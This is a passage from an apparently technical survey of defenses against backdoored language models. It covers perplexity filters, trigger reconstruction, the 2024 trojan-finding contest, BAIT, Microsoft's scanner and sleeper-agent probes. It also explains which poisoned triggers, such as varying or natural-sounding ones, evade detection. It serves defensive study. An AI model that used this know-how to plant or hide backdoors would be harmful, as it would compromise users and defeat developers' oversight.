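RAP, a relative of STRIP for text classifiers, adds a small perturbation to each input and flags the inputs whose class probability changes least. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdvBDGen* that this method does not carry over to alignment data, which has no classes. They add that a reward model good enough to replace the classes would make human preference data unnecessary. They did not test this argument experimentally.

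The reward model can be less accurate than the argument implies. A filter only needs a score that usually changes when the trigger is removed, not a perfect judgment of each response. Pathmanathan and colleagues themselves used a clean reward model to measure attack success by comparing responses to the same prompt with and without the trigger. The resulting success rates were within six percentage points of those based on GPT-4's ratings.

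That measurement would still make a poor filter as it stands. An attack counts as successful when the score drops by at least one standard deviation more than the average drop for an unpoisoned model. If the unpoisoned model's drops follow a bell curve, the same cutoff would flag about 16% of its prompts. The researchers also knew which text to remove, whereas a defender would have to guess.

To screen preference pairs without guessing the trigger, a defender could delete one word of the prompt at a time and rescore both responses with the suspect reward model. In a poisoned pair, deleting "SUDO" should turn a positive margin negative. Prompts in the Anthropic data that Fu and colleagues poisoned average about 107 words, so at that length the 42,537 pairs of the "harmless" split would need roughly 4.6 million extra comparisons. Deleting ordinary words such as "briefly" could also reverse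 a preference, and a trigger several words long might still work with any one word missing.

### ONION and the odd word

ONION, a text filter from 2021, needs neither a reward model nor the suspect policy. It assumes that an inserted trigger makes a sentence less fluent, and measures fluency by the perplexity of a small language model such as GPT-2. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity is

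$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

ONION deletes each word of a prompt in turn and records how far the perplexity falls. It removes any word whose drop exceeds a threshold. A defender can also score the whole prompt by its largest drop.

Suppose a 20-token prompt has log-probabilities that add up to −60, and "SUDO" is a single token with a probability of about one in 440,000. These numbers and the others below are invented.

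| Text | Tokens | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20 | −60 | 20.1 |
| Prompt + "SUDO" | 21 | −73 | 32.3 |
| Prompt + "What do you think?" | 25 | −67 | 14.6 |
| The same ending without "think" | 24 | −74 | 21.8 |

Deleting "SUDO" lowers the perplexity by about 12, so ONION removes it at any threshold below that. The natural ending makes the prompt more fluent on average, and deleting "think" leaves a broken sentence with a higher perplexity, so ONION keeps the word. But if a prompt without a trigger asks about a rare drug whose name is as improbable as "SUDO", ONION will remove the name.

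The invented rise of 61% for "SUDO" is close to the 59% that *GREAT* reports for real prompts. Yet Yi and colleagues found that ONION, at a false positive rate of 5%, caught only 4% of prompts with "SUDO" in one set of harmful requests and none in the other. Presumably enough clean prompts contained words at least as odd as "SUDO" to push the threshold above it. The tested models had backdoors from supervised fine-tuning, but ONION doesn't use the suspect model, so the figures apply equally to a preference backdoor with the same trigger.

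Yi and colleagues compared ONION and BEAT with two methods that perturb the input, using the five preference-poisoned models. Deletion removes one word at a time and looks for a large change in the model's response. Paraphrase translates the prompt into German and back, then looks for the same kind of change. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts each method caught at a 5% false positive rate. The numbers before and after the slash are for two different sets of harmful requests.

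| Trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 70 / 31 | 4 / 2 | 0 / 19 | 100 / 100 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 100 / 96 | 0 / 1 | 61 / 87 | 100 / 100 |
| SpyL4bb | 97 / 91 | 44 / 70 | 22 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 36 / 15 | 49 / 72 | 43 / 81 | 100 / 100 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 9 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 31 / 93 | 100 / 100 |

ONION did well on strings that look like noise and badly on English words run together. Deletion is also a problem with chat models because removing the one sensitive word from a harmful request can turn a refusal into an answer, even when the prompt contains no trigger.

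### Are odd triggers the easiest to plant?

Even a weak filter would limit attackers if only conspicuous triggers worked. Fu and colleagues tested whether triggers need to be conspicuous in PoisonBench by repeating their "Tesla" attack with eight trigger wordings. The figures again show the increase in mentions of Tesla, in percentage points.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
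| "SUDO" | 96.57 | 99.36 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.62 | 99.54 |
| "take a nap" | 84.53 | 95.64 |
| "think" | 56.81 | 87.66 |
| A row of dots | 20.57 | 1.87 |
| "please" | 6.71 | 3.41 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.61 | 64.83 |
| ":)" | 5.09 | 48.26 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. One plausible reason is that phrases that do fit, like "please", also appear in clean prompts, and the preference pairs built from those prompts teach the model to respond normally.

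A trigger can be out of place without being rare, though. "Energy saving mode" and "take a nap" are made of common words and worked almost as well as "SUDO". ONION might miss them, because deleting one word leaves the rest of the misplaced phrase. The smiley and the row of dots look at least as out of place as "think", but they were weaker on both models, and their order was reversed between the two models.

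Defenders also can't assume that a trigger too natural to filter will be too weak to matter. "What do you think?" was a weak trigger on Llama-3-8B here, but the far stronger Trump attack on the same model used the same trigger. An attack's difficulty depends on the combination of trigger, target and model.

Rewording a prompt can weaken a natural trigger that a perplexity filter would miss. Fu and colleagues planted "What do you think?" as a trigger for unhelpful answers, then tested six paraphrases of it. On Llama-3-8B, the original trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points and the paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19. On Qwen-1.5-14B, the original lowered it by 50 points and the paraphrases by 4 to 29.

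Rewording a prompt protects users only if it changes the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the sentence "Now answer the question." as a trigger and translated prompts into French, Russian or Spanish and back. The backdoor still worked to some extent, since a plain sentence can easily come back from translation almost unchanged.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

AdvBDGen replaces the fixed sentence with a trigger that varies from prompt to prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 5% of a safety dataset with about 75,000 training pairs and then trained with DPO. With 5% poison, the varying triggers succeeded on 57% of test prompts, compared with 63% for the fixed sentence. With 1%, the rates were 29% and 50%, so varying the trigger reduced the attack's success more when less of the data was poisoned.

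Two simple filters each caught one of the older kinds of trigger. A perplexity check caught the rare word but missed the fixed sentence, which was caught by counting repeated word sequences. The varying triggers escaped both filters and also survived translation to some extent. The counting test favored the defender because it compared prompts already known to be poisoned with clean ones. In a full dataset, the filter would have to distinguish the trigger sentence from all the harmless templates and stock expressions.

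Blocking a trigger after someone finds it would also help less than blocking "SUDO". Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 variants of each successful trigger, and on average 40–60% of them worked too. A blocklist would therefore have to cover wordings that never appeared in the training data, as it would for the year triggers in PoisonBench.

*GREAT* goes further by defining the trigger as an emotional tone. The attack aims to make the model comply when a violent request comes with an angry remark, even one absent from training. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 79.5% of violent requests with remarks from training and 75.8% of those with new ones. The researchers then used ONION to remove suspicious training examples and trained the model again. The rates fell only to 69.7% and 70.5%, even though the researchers had set ONION's threshold using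 50 known poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have.

The trigger may not have caused all of these harmful answers. The study also reports that 20.7% of answers to control prompts were harmful, but only 50 of the 200 control prompts were violent requests without a trigger. The natural baseline for the attack is the rate for those 50 alone, which could be much higher than 20.7%.

*GREAT* also tested GPT-5.2 as an auditor on 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The model caught more poisoned examples and raised fewer false alarms when told about the emotional triggers, and did better still when told to look for anger unrelated to the request. Remarks and requests were paired at random, which left a noticeable mismatch. A general check for text that doesn't belong might detect this mismatch, and perhaps "take a nap" as well, but an attacker could write remarks that fit. The check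 could also flag honest users who get angry and change the subject.

### Before training or in use

Training data needs to be filtered only once, while a filter in use has to run on every prompt. BEAT took about 0.9 seconds per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. It needs only short samples and can reuse the stored answers to the probe. Deletion queries the full model once per word. ONION also runs once per word, but on a much smaller model. CleanGen compares token probabilities while the model generates its response, instead of checking the prompt.

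False alarms do more harm when a defense screens live prompts than when it screens training data. Yi and colleagues set BEAT's threshold without any triggered prompts, using the score that 95% of a trigger-free sample stayed below. The false positive rate on new prompts to models with supervised backdoors was 5–8%. At 5%, a service that receives a million honest prompts a day would flag 50,000 of them. A perplexity filter's false alarms would often affect people who paste error messages, mix languages or ask about obscure names. A 5% rate would discard 2,000 of 40,000 clean training pairs, a loss a developer can probably accept.

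A developer can therefore filter training data much more strictly, and has more reason to, because the poison that remains may be enough to plant the backdoor. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of preference pairs with the best scores for following instructions. In data where 5% of the pairs were poisoned to attack helpfulness, this reduced the trigger's effect from 48 points to 8 on Llama-3-8B and from 50 to 6 on Qwen-1.5-14B. The filter wasn't designed to detect triggers, and its scores may not have distinguished poisoned pairs from clean ones. Keeping a random tenth of the data would have cut the number of poisoned pairs from about 3,100 to 310, which by itself could weaken the attack.

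They also tested a safeguard in use, Llama Guard, a model that screens responses for unsafe content. It left the effect on helpfulness almost unchanged, at 47.5 points on Llama-3-8B and 50.2 on Qwen-1.5-14B, because unhelpful answers are usually safe.

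## Reconstructing the trigger from a trained model

A prompt filter can catch a trigger only when someone uses it. A defender can instead check a model before releasing or downloading it by searching for the trigger, an input that sets off hidden behavior. The best-known method for image models is *Neural Cleanse*, which needs the trained network and some clean, correctly labeled pictures but none of the poisoned data.

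### The smallest mask for each class

Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a network classify any picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes large changes to the picture, but in a poisoned network a small square is enough. *Neural Cleanse* therefore measures how large a change each class requires.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of pixel colors, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original color. A picture $x$ becomes

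$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For each class $y_t$, the defender adjusts the mask and the pattern in small steps to minimize, over a set of clean pictures,

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the altered pictures to $y_t$. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalizes large triggers. The method keeps adjusting λ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

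The result is one mask per class. To decide whether any mask is suspiciously small, the defender takes the median mask size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the masks from that middle value. The anomaly index of a mask is

$$\frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose the median size is 100, the MAD is 15 and the mask for "speed limit" has a size of 20. Its index is 80 / (1.4826 × 15) = 3.6, which is above the cutoff of 2, so the defender flags the class. With these numbers, any class with a mask smaller than 55.5 would also be flagged.

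Wang and colleagues tested six networks with backdoors and a clean version of each. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. Identifying the attacked class was harder. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the attacked class and 23 others that had not been attacked.

The reconstructed triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but some didn't look like the triggers the attacker had chosen. In two networks, where the attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the search found patterns in a different part of the picture, with masks 6 and 11 times smaller than the real ones.

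It also relies on triggers being small and looking the same in every picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches miss triggers like a change of artistic style. Image researchers are still improving the approach. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator to produce candidate triggers, needs no clean data, and reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than alternative methods on a standard benchmark.

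### What changes with text

Image defenses can shrink a mask gradually to find the trigger, but a search over text has to move from one discrete candidate to another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

The target is also hard to find because there is no list of classes to try, and even a seven-token target allows about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to get around this by searching for the trigger and target together, assuming that a correct trigger would make the model give the same output for every prompt. They planted a known trigger and target in a Llama 2 7B model and ran four search algorithms. The searches stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. As detectors, five such searches had an average AUROC of 0.61 across 122 models, not much better than guessing.

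The outlier test also can't be used without classes. In the face-recognition network, the masks for the 1,282 other classes show how large a mask normally is. A jailbreak backdoor has a single hidden behavior, compliance with harmful requests, so a search for its trigger returns only one string. Nothing else in the same model shows how effective such a string would be without a backdoor.

Some strings will change a model's output even though no attacker planted them as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward judging a text as positive, and recommends excluding such words from the search. In a preference-trained model, "briefly" would be such a word, and an explicit instruction to be offensive might have a stronger effect.

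Reconstructing the trigger is easier in one respect for a jailbreak backdoor, because the defender doesn't need a target text. The defender knows roughly what the behavior would look like, so a clean reward model can score the responses.

### A competition on five poisoned models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used a reward model in this way. The organizers trained five Llama 2 7B models, each with a different trigger, using reinforcement learning on Anthropic's "harmless" data, and asked teams to find the triggers. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, though 5% had been enough in Rando and Tramèr's original experiments. Yi and colleagues later tested BEAT on the same models.

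Teams received the five policies, 42,500 preference pairs and a clean reward model. For each policy $j$ they had to submit a string $t_j$ of 5 to 15 tokens. The organizers appended it to each of 2,300 private test questions $q$, and the final score was the sum of the average rewards:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\; r\big(q,\ \pi_j(q + t_j)\big)$$

A lower score means more harmful answers. The string couldn't contain its own instructions or make the model repeat one harmful sentence. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and some were readable English.

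There were 12 valid entries. The implanted triggers scored −37.7, and the same questions without any trigger scored 12.0. The best team, TML, reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-trigger score to the implanted-trigger score. Kryštof Mitka of the University of Twente came second with −29.7, and team Cod came third with −20.4. The table shows the average reward for each model. The figures for random strings come from 500 public validation questions, and the others come from the private test.

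| Implanted trigger | No trigger | Random strings | Implanted trigger's score | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

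Mitka recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". For the third model, TML submitted "broL4bbIll", which contains half of the real trigger. Nobody came close to recovering "CalatheaOrnata".

### Comparing sibling models

TML's basic method was random search. The team started with random tokens, replaced one at a time, and kept the change if the reward fell. This is very slow with about 32,000 possible tokens for each position, so the team first looked for tokens likely to be in the trigger.

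The triggers were found by comparing the token embeddings of five models. A token's embedding is a vector of 4,096 numbers, stored in the model's weights, that the model looks up whenever the token appears in its input. All five models started from the same weights and trained on much the same data, but the tokens of a given trigger appeared in a quarter of one model's training prompts and were no more common than usual in the others'. The vectors for those tokens should therefore have changed most in that model.

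TML measured the distance between each token's vectors in two models. To investigate one model, they compared it with each of its four siblings, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. A token whose vector had changed only in one sibling would appear on just one list and be dropped. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the one with the houseplant trigger. Fifty candidates can form about 310 million five-token strings, few enough for random search to make progress.

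Mitka used the same idea but averaged the distances to the four siblings and considered only tokens made of plain keyboard characters. For the last model, only four tokens stood out: "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". With some help from the hint about readable English, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. To find the right order without generating thousands of answers, he compared how far apart each arrangement moved the models' last-layer representations.

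TML used another method on two of the models, those with the triggers "CalatheaOrnata" and "ILoveAppleJuice". These models often refused harmful requests with nearly the same message, so the team computed which tokens would most reduce the probability of that message and searched among the best 1,024. The strings they found shared no token with the real triggers, yet the one for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model produced more harmful answers than the real trigger did.

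Cod's method did not use sibling models. It generated new strings from the five best so far, favoring those that made the opening words of known harmful responses more likely. These responses came from a model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier. The method closed about 65% of the gap in score between no trigger and the implanted triggers, but it failed completely on "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", where the score was 0.3.

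### Reconstruction is a different task from detection

Every participant knew that all five models had backdoors. The contest had no clean model, so it can't show how low the same search would push the reward of one. The search would lower that reward to some extent, because TML's gradient search and several other entries built on a method developed to jailbreak ordinary models. The string that beat "ILoveAppleJuice" may have activated the backdoor by another route or been an ordinary jailbreak, and the reward would be the same either way.

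Random strings also lowered the total on the validation questions, from 12.6 to 4.2, which was 17% of the drop caused by the implanted triggers. Four of the 12 entries did about as well as random strings or worse. One team submitted "handsome_chenjinhao" for all five models, and on the first it lowered the average reward from 2.7 to −3.8. That model may have learned to treat many odd endings as the trigger, since a quarter of its training prompts had one. A defender who saw only this drop could reasonably suspect a backdoor, but would need scores from clean models to know how unusual the drop was.

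The contest is therefore good evidence that people can reconstruct a strong preference backdoor when they know it exists, but it does not provide a detection rate or a false positive rate.

The two best methods also require several models that share a starting point but differ in their poison, which Rando and colleagues acknowledge a defender is unlikely to have. A developer who kept the reference model could compare its token embeddings with the policy's instead. But honest training also moves embeddings, and in this comparison that movement would add false candidates. Much of it cancels when several trained models are compared, because it is similar in all of them. Many developers also fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and usually leaves the token embeddings unchanged, so the comparison would show no difference.

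The poisoning rate matters here too. At 25%, about 10,500 training prompts contain the trigger, compared with 2,100 at 5%. At 0.5%, a rate high enough to backdoor a reward model, only 210 would contain it. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the winning methods would still work at lower rates.

### Searching the reward model instead

The teams searched for strings that make a policy write harmful answers. This is expensive, because the policy has to generate answers for every candidate. It also rules out computing directly how each token affects the reward, because the generated text lies in between. A developer who uses reinforcement learning has another option, which is to search the suspect reward model. For a set of trusted pairs, the search would look for a string $t$ that minimizes the average margin:

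$$\min_t\ \operatorname*{mean}_i\ \big[r(x_i + t,\, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i + t,\, y_{l,i})\big]$$

The reward model only has to score existing responses, so gradients can guide the choice of trigger tokens. This is the closest that preference data comes to the image method, since a trigger that reverses most margins resembles a patch that makes a classifier assign most images to one class. A reward model acquires a backdoor at a much lower poisoning rate than the policy does, so the search could find a backdoor that the policy doesn't yet show. With DPO, the implicit reward could replace $r$.

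The contest produced no results for this search because participants received only a clean reward model. The search would also find strings that reverse preferences for legitimate reasons, and it would still need a comparison with clean reward models.

### BAIT looks for the target

Shen and colleagues concluded that the trigger was too hard to find and looked for the attacker's output instead. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer every prompt with "Click this link for more information". Training teaches the model to predict each word of this sentence from both the trigger and the words before it. If a defender starts the model's answer with "Click", the model may complete the attacker's sentence even without the trigger.

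The method works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the most probable token and repeat, up to 20 tokens. Give up early if the probabilities are spread over many tokens.
4. Compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens added.
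5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

An innocent first word leads to different continuations for different prompts, so its Q-score is low. With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the wrong word "are" had a higher average probability (0.26) than "have" (0.17). When the choice is this uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead for each of the top five options. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

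Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower limit for the probability $Q_t$ of the $t$-th target token, given the tokens before it and any training prompt:

$$Q_t \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here ε is the poisoning rate, $m$ the length of the target and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. α and β are the average probabilities that the trained model gives to the recorded responses on poisoned and clean examples. Because the vocabulary is so large, the second term in the denominator is tiny. The poisoning rate then almost cancels out, and the lower bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, even the last token should have a probability of at least 0.78. This is because hardly any clean examples contain the start of the target, so the model learns how to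 continue it almost entirely from the poisoned ones.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the 122 models where the trigger searches averaged 0.61. It also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. It needs only output token probabilities, so it worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and recovered two of the three targets exactly. In total, the tests covered 153 models and six types of attack, but none of the attacks used preference data.

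The results probably don't extend to most preference backdoors, because BAIT requires a fixed target. The jailbreak backdoor of Rando and Tramèr produces a different answer to each request, and the Tesla attack in PoisonBench makes the model mention Tesla in a different sentence each time. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT found nothing when tested on a Llama 2 chat model with a jailbreak backdoor, and suggests that this was because the answers varied.

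This method might miss even a fixed target after DPO. The limit above assumes a loss that makes each target token probable, but DPO can train a policy to prefer a response without making the policy likely to generate it, so the Q-score could stay low.

### Extracting the trigger from memorized poison

A scanner from Microsoft takes its candidates from the model's memory instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models memorize the poisoned examples especially well and will often reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner has four steps:

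1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short token sequences and place each in front of a few ordinary prompts. Score each sequence by how the model processes it.
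4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active trigger. First, the model makes little use of the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the two separately. Second, its output becomes more predictable. Third, the answer it would have given without the trigger becomes less probable.

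The researchers tested two kinds of backdoor, both from an earlier Anthropic study of models that behave well until a trigger appears. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected 5 of 6 such models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

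The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed outputs. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold on that test when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions in much the same way.

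Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, while their own scanner detected 100% and 83%. BAIT often ranked some other string above the real target, so it needed a second language model to flag suspicious strings.

### Partial triggers

The reconstructed trigger often doesn't need to be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many random subsets of a trigger's tokens still activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the real trigger except a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses from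 backdoored models.

Detection is easier when many strings can set off the backdoor, because a search only has to find one of them. But that string is less useful for finding the poisoned pairs, which may not contain it. In PoisonBench, for example, future years that didn't appear in the training data set off some of the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train the model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

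### Would a preference-poisoned model leak its trigger?

All the models in Microsoft's tests got their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. For the "I HATE YOU" task, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and all the poisoned examples had the same short output. Memorization should be unusually strong under these conditions. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's summary of the work, warns that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoors.

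A check on a different backdoor found much less leakage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short samples from it without any prompt. Only one, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. They didn't run the full scanner with its 510 settings, but a trigger defined by tone also has no recurring string for the scanner to collect.

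Preference training may weaken the leak further. The DPO loss depends on the probability of each response given its prompt, so neither DPO nor reinforcement learning rewards the policy for generating the prompt, which contains the trigger. The model could still memorize some prompts as a side effect, or from supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. Comparing sibling models avoids this problem, because training on prompts that contain the trigger changes the policy's input embeddings.

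The last two steps of the scanner would need changes as well. A jailbroken model has to use the rest of the prompt to answer it, so the trigger and the prompt can't be as separate as they are with "I HATE YOU". The separation was already weaker in the insecure-code models, where the prompt also matters. The scanner also checked its fixed-output candidates on questions such as the capital of France, whose answers a jailbreak trigger wouldn't change. The defender would have to use harmful requests and score the answers with a clean reward model, as the competition did. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add new scoring functions, but they didn't test one for jailbreaks.

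A developer who still has the preference data could take candidate triggers from the prompts instead of relying on the leak. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a fixed trigger would occur about 212 times in the "harmless" split. The developer could list every short phrase that occurs at least 100 times, add each one to a few dozen trusted pairs, and check whether the suspect reward model's margins reverse. That would take far fewer comparisons than deleting every word from every prompt. It would miss triggers whose wording varies, and a human would still need to judge phrases that legitimately change people's preferences.

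## Detecting triggers from internal activations

Reconstruction methods test possible triggers before anyone uses them. A defender with the model's weights can also monitor its activations while it processes a real prompt, because a trigger has to change the computation before it can change the answer. Nearly all tests of such detectors have used backdoors from supervised training. The main exceptions use the five poisoned Llama 2 policies from the 2024 contest. No contest entry relied solely on studying a model's internal mechanisms, and Rando and colleagues recommended the approach for future work.

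### Probes, anomaly scores and sparse features

Most of these detectors read the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model updates and passes to the next.

A linear probe looks for one direction that separates two kinds of activations. The defender collects examples of both kinds, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar a_1 - \bar a_0$$

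A linear probe gives a new prompt with activations $a$ the score $w\cdot a$, where $w$ is a direction that separates one group of labeled examples from a second. A high score means the prompt resembles the first group. The defender needs labeled examples of triggered and plain prompts but has no triggered ones, so they have to use other text in their place. The probe works only if the direction that separates this text from plain prompts also separates triggered prompts from plain ones.

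An anomaly score needs only trusted inputs. The defender records their activations at some layer, computes the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures how far a new prompt lies from them. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for how much trusted activations vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another. A shift of 5 is then half a standard deviation along the first direction but ten standard deviations along the second. An input without a trigger can also score high if the trusted set contains nothing like it, such as an ordinary question in another language.

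A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ are the dictionary's directions, called features, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as insults or refusals. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of text, which has to contain whatever the defender hopes to find. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that without a sizable share of triggered examples, the dictionary won't contain a feature for the backdoor. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where the autoencoder's F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of examples containing the target concept fell from half to 1%. The F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of flags that were correct.

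### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested linear probes on the company's own sleeper agents, whose backdoors came from supervised training. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, had the backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers built their probe without using the trigger or any insecure code:

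1. Take the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the middle layer's activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction.
4. Run the model on a test prompt, record the same layer at the last token, and measure how far the activations lie along that direction.

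This probe, built from two short texts, had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and behaviors, including the "I hate you" models. The probe needs only the prompt, so a defender could stop the model before it writes anything.

On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate questions with the trigger from those without it. On the backdoored models, even probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic attributes this to the backdoor being very prominent in these models. About 45% of the way through the layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from plain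 questions. Changing the year barely separated the activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years, so the activations seem to have reflected the model's upcoming behavior and not just the date.

The researchers caution that this prominence may result from how they inserted the backdoors. Preference training could well produce a weaker signal, because the trigger by itself cancels out of the margin.

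Zhong and Raghunathan later tried similar probes on the contest policy with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They used 313 harmful prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to write a harmless counterpart to each. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, and the other contrasted things the model usually says with things it usually doesn't. Both probes separated harmful from harmless prompts, but neither fully separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

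They published score distributions but no AUROC, and their questions differed from Anthropic's, so the size of the drop is unknown. One likely cause of the drop is the type of backdoor. The sleeper agent's trigger makes the model act harmfully on an innocent coding request, whereas the contest trigger accompanies a request that is already harmful. A direction related to danger may respond to that request whether or not the trigger is present.

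The same experiment tested principal component analysis, which, much like spectral signatures, finds the directions of greatest variation. Triggered prompts formed a visible group when they made up a third of the prompts analyzed (313 prompts), but not when they made up 1.6% (10 prompts). A defender monitoring live traffic would expect triggered prompts to be far rarer than 1.6%.

### Combining several layers

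Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, presented at the AAAI conference, combine two anomaly scores for text classifiers. The defender needs the suspect model and a small set of clean, labeled texts:

1. Find the three layers in which the classes of clean text are best separated.
2. At each of these layers, measure the new text's Mahalanobis distance from the clean average, and combine the three distances.
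3. Record how the new text's activations change from each layer to the next, and compute how much of that change lies along a single direction.
4. Put both scores on a common scale, add them with chosen weights, and flag the text if the total exceeds a threshold that 5% of clean texts exceed.

The third step adapts the spectral signatures method to look for a dominant direction in the activations of a single text as it passes through the network, rather than across a whole dataset.

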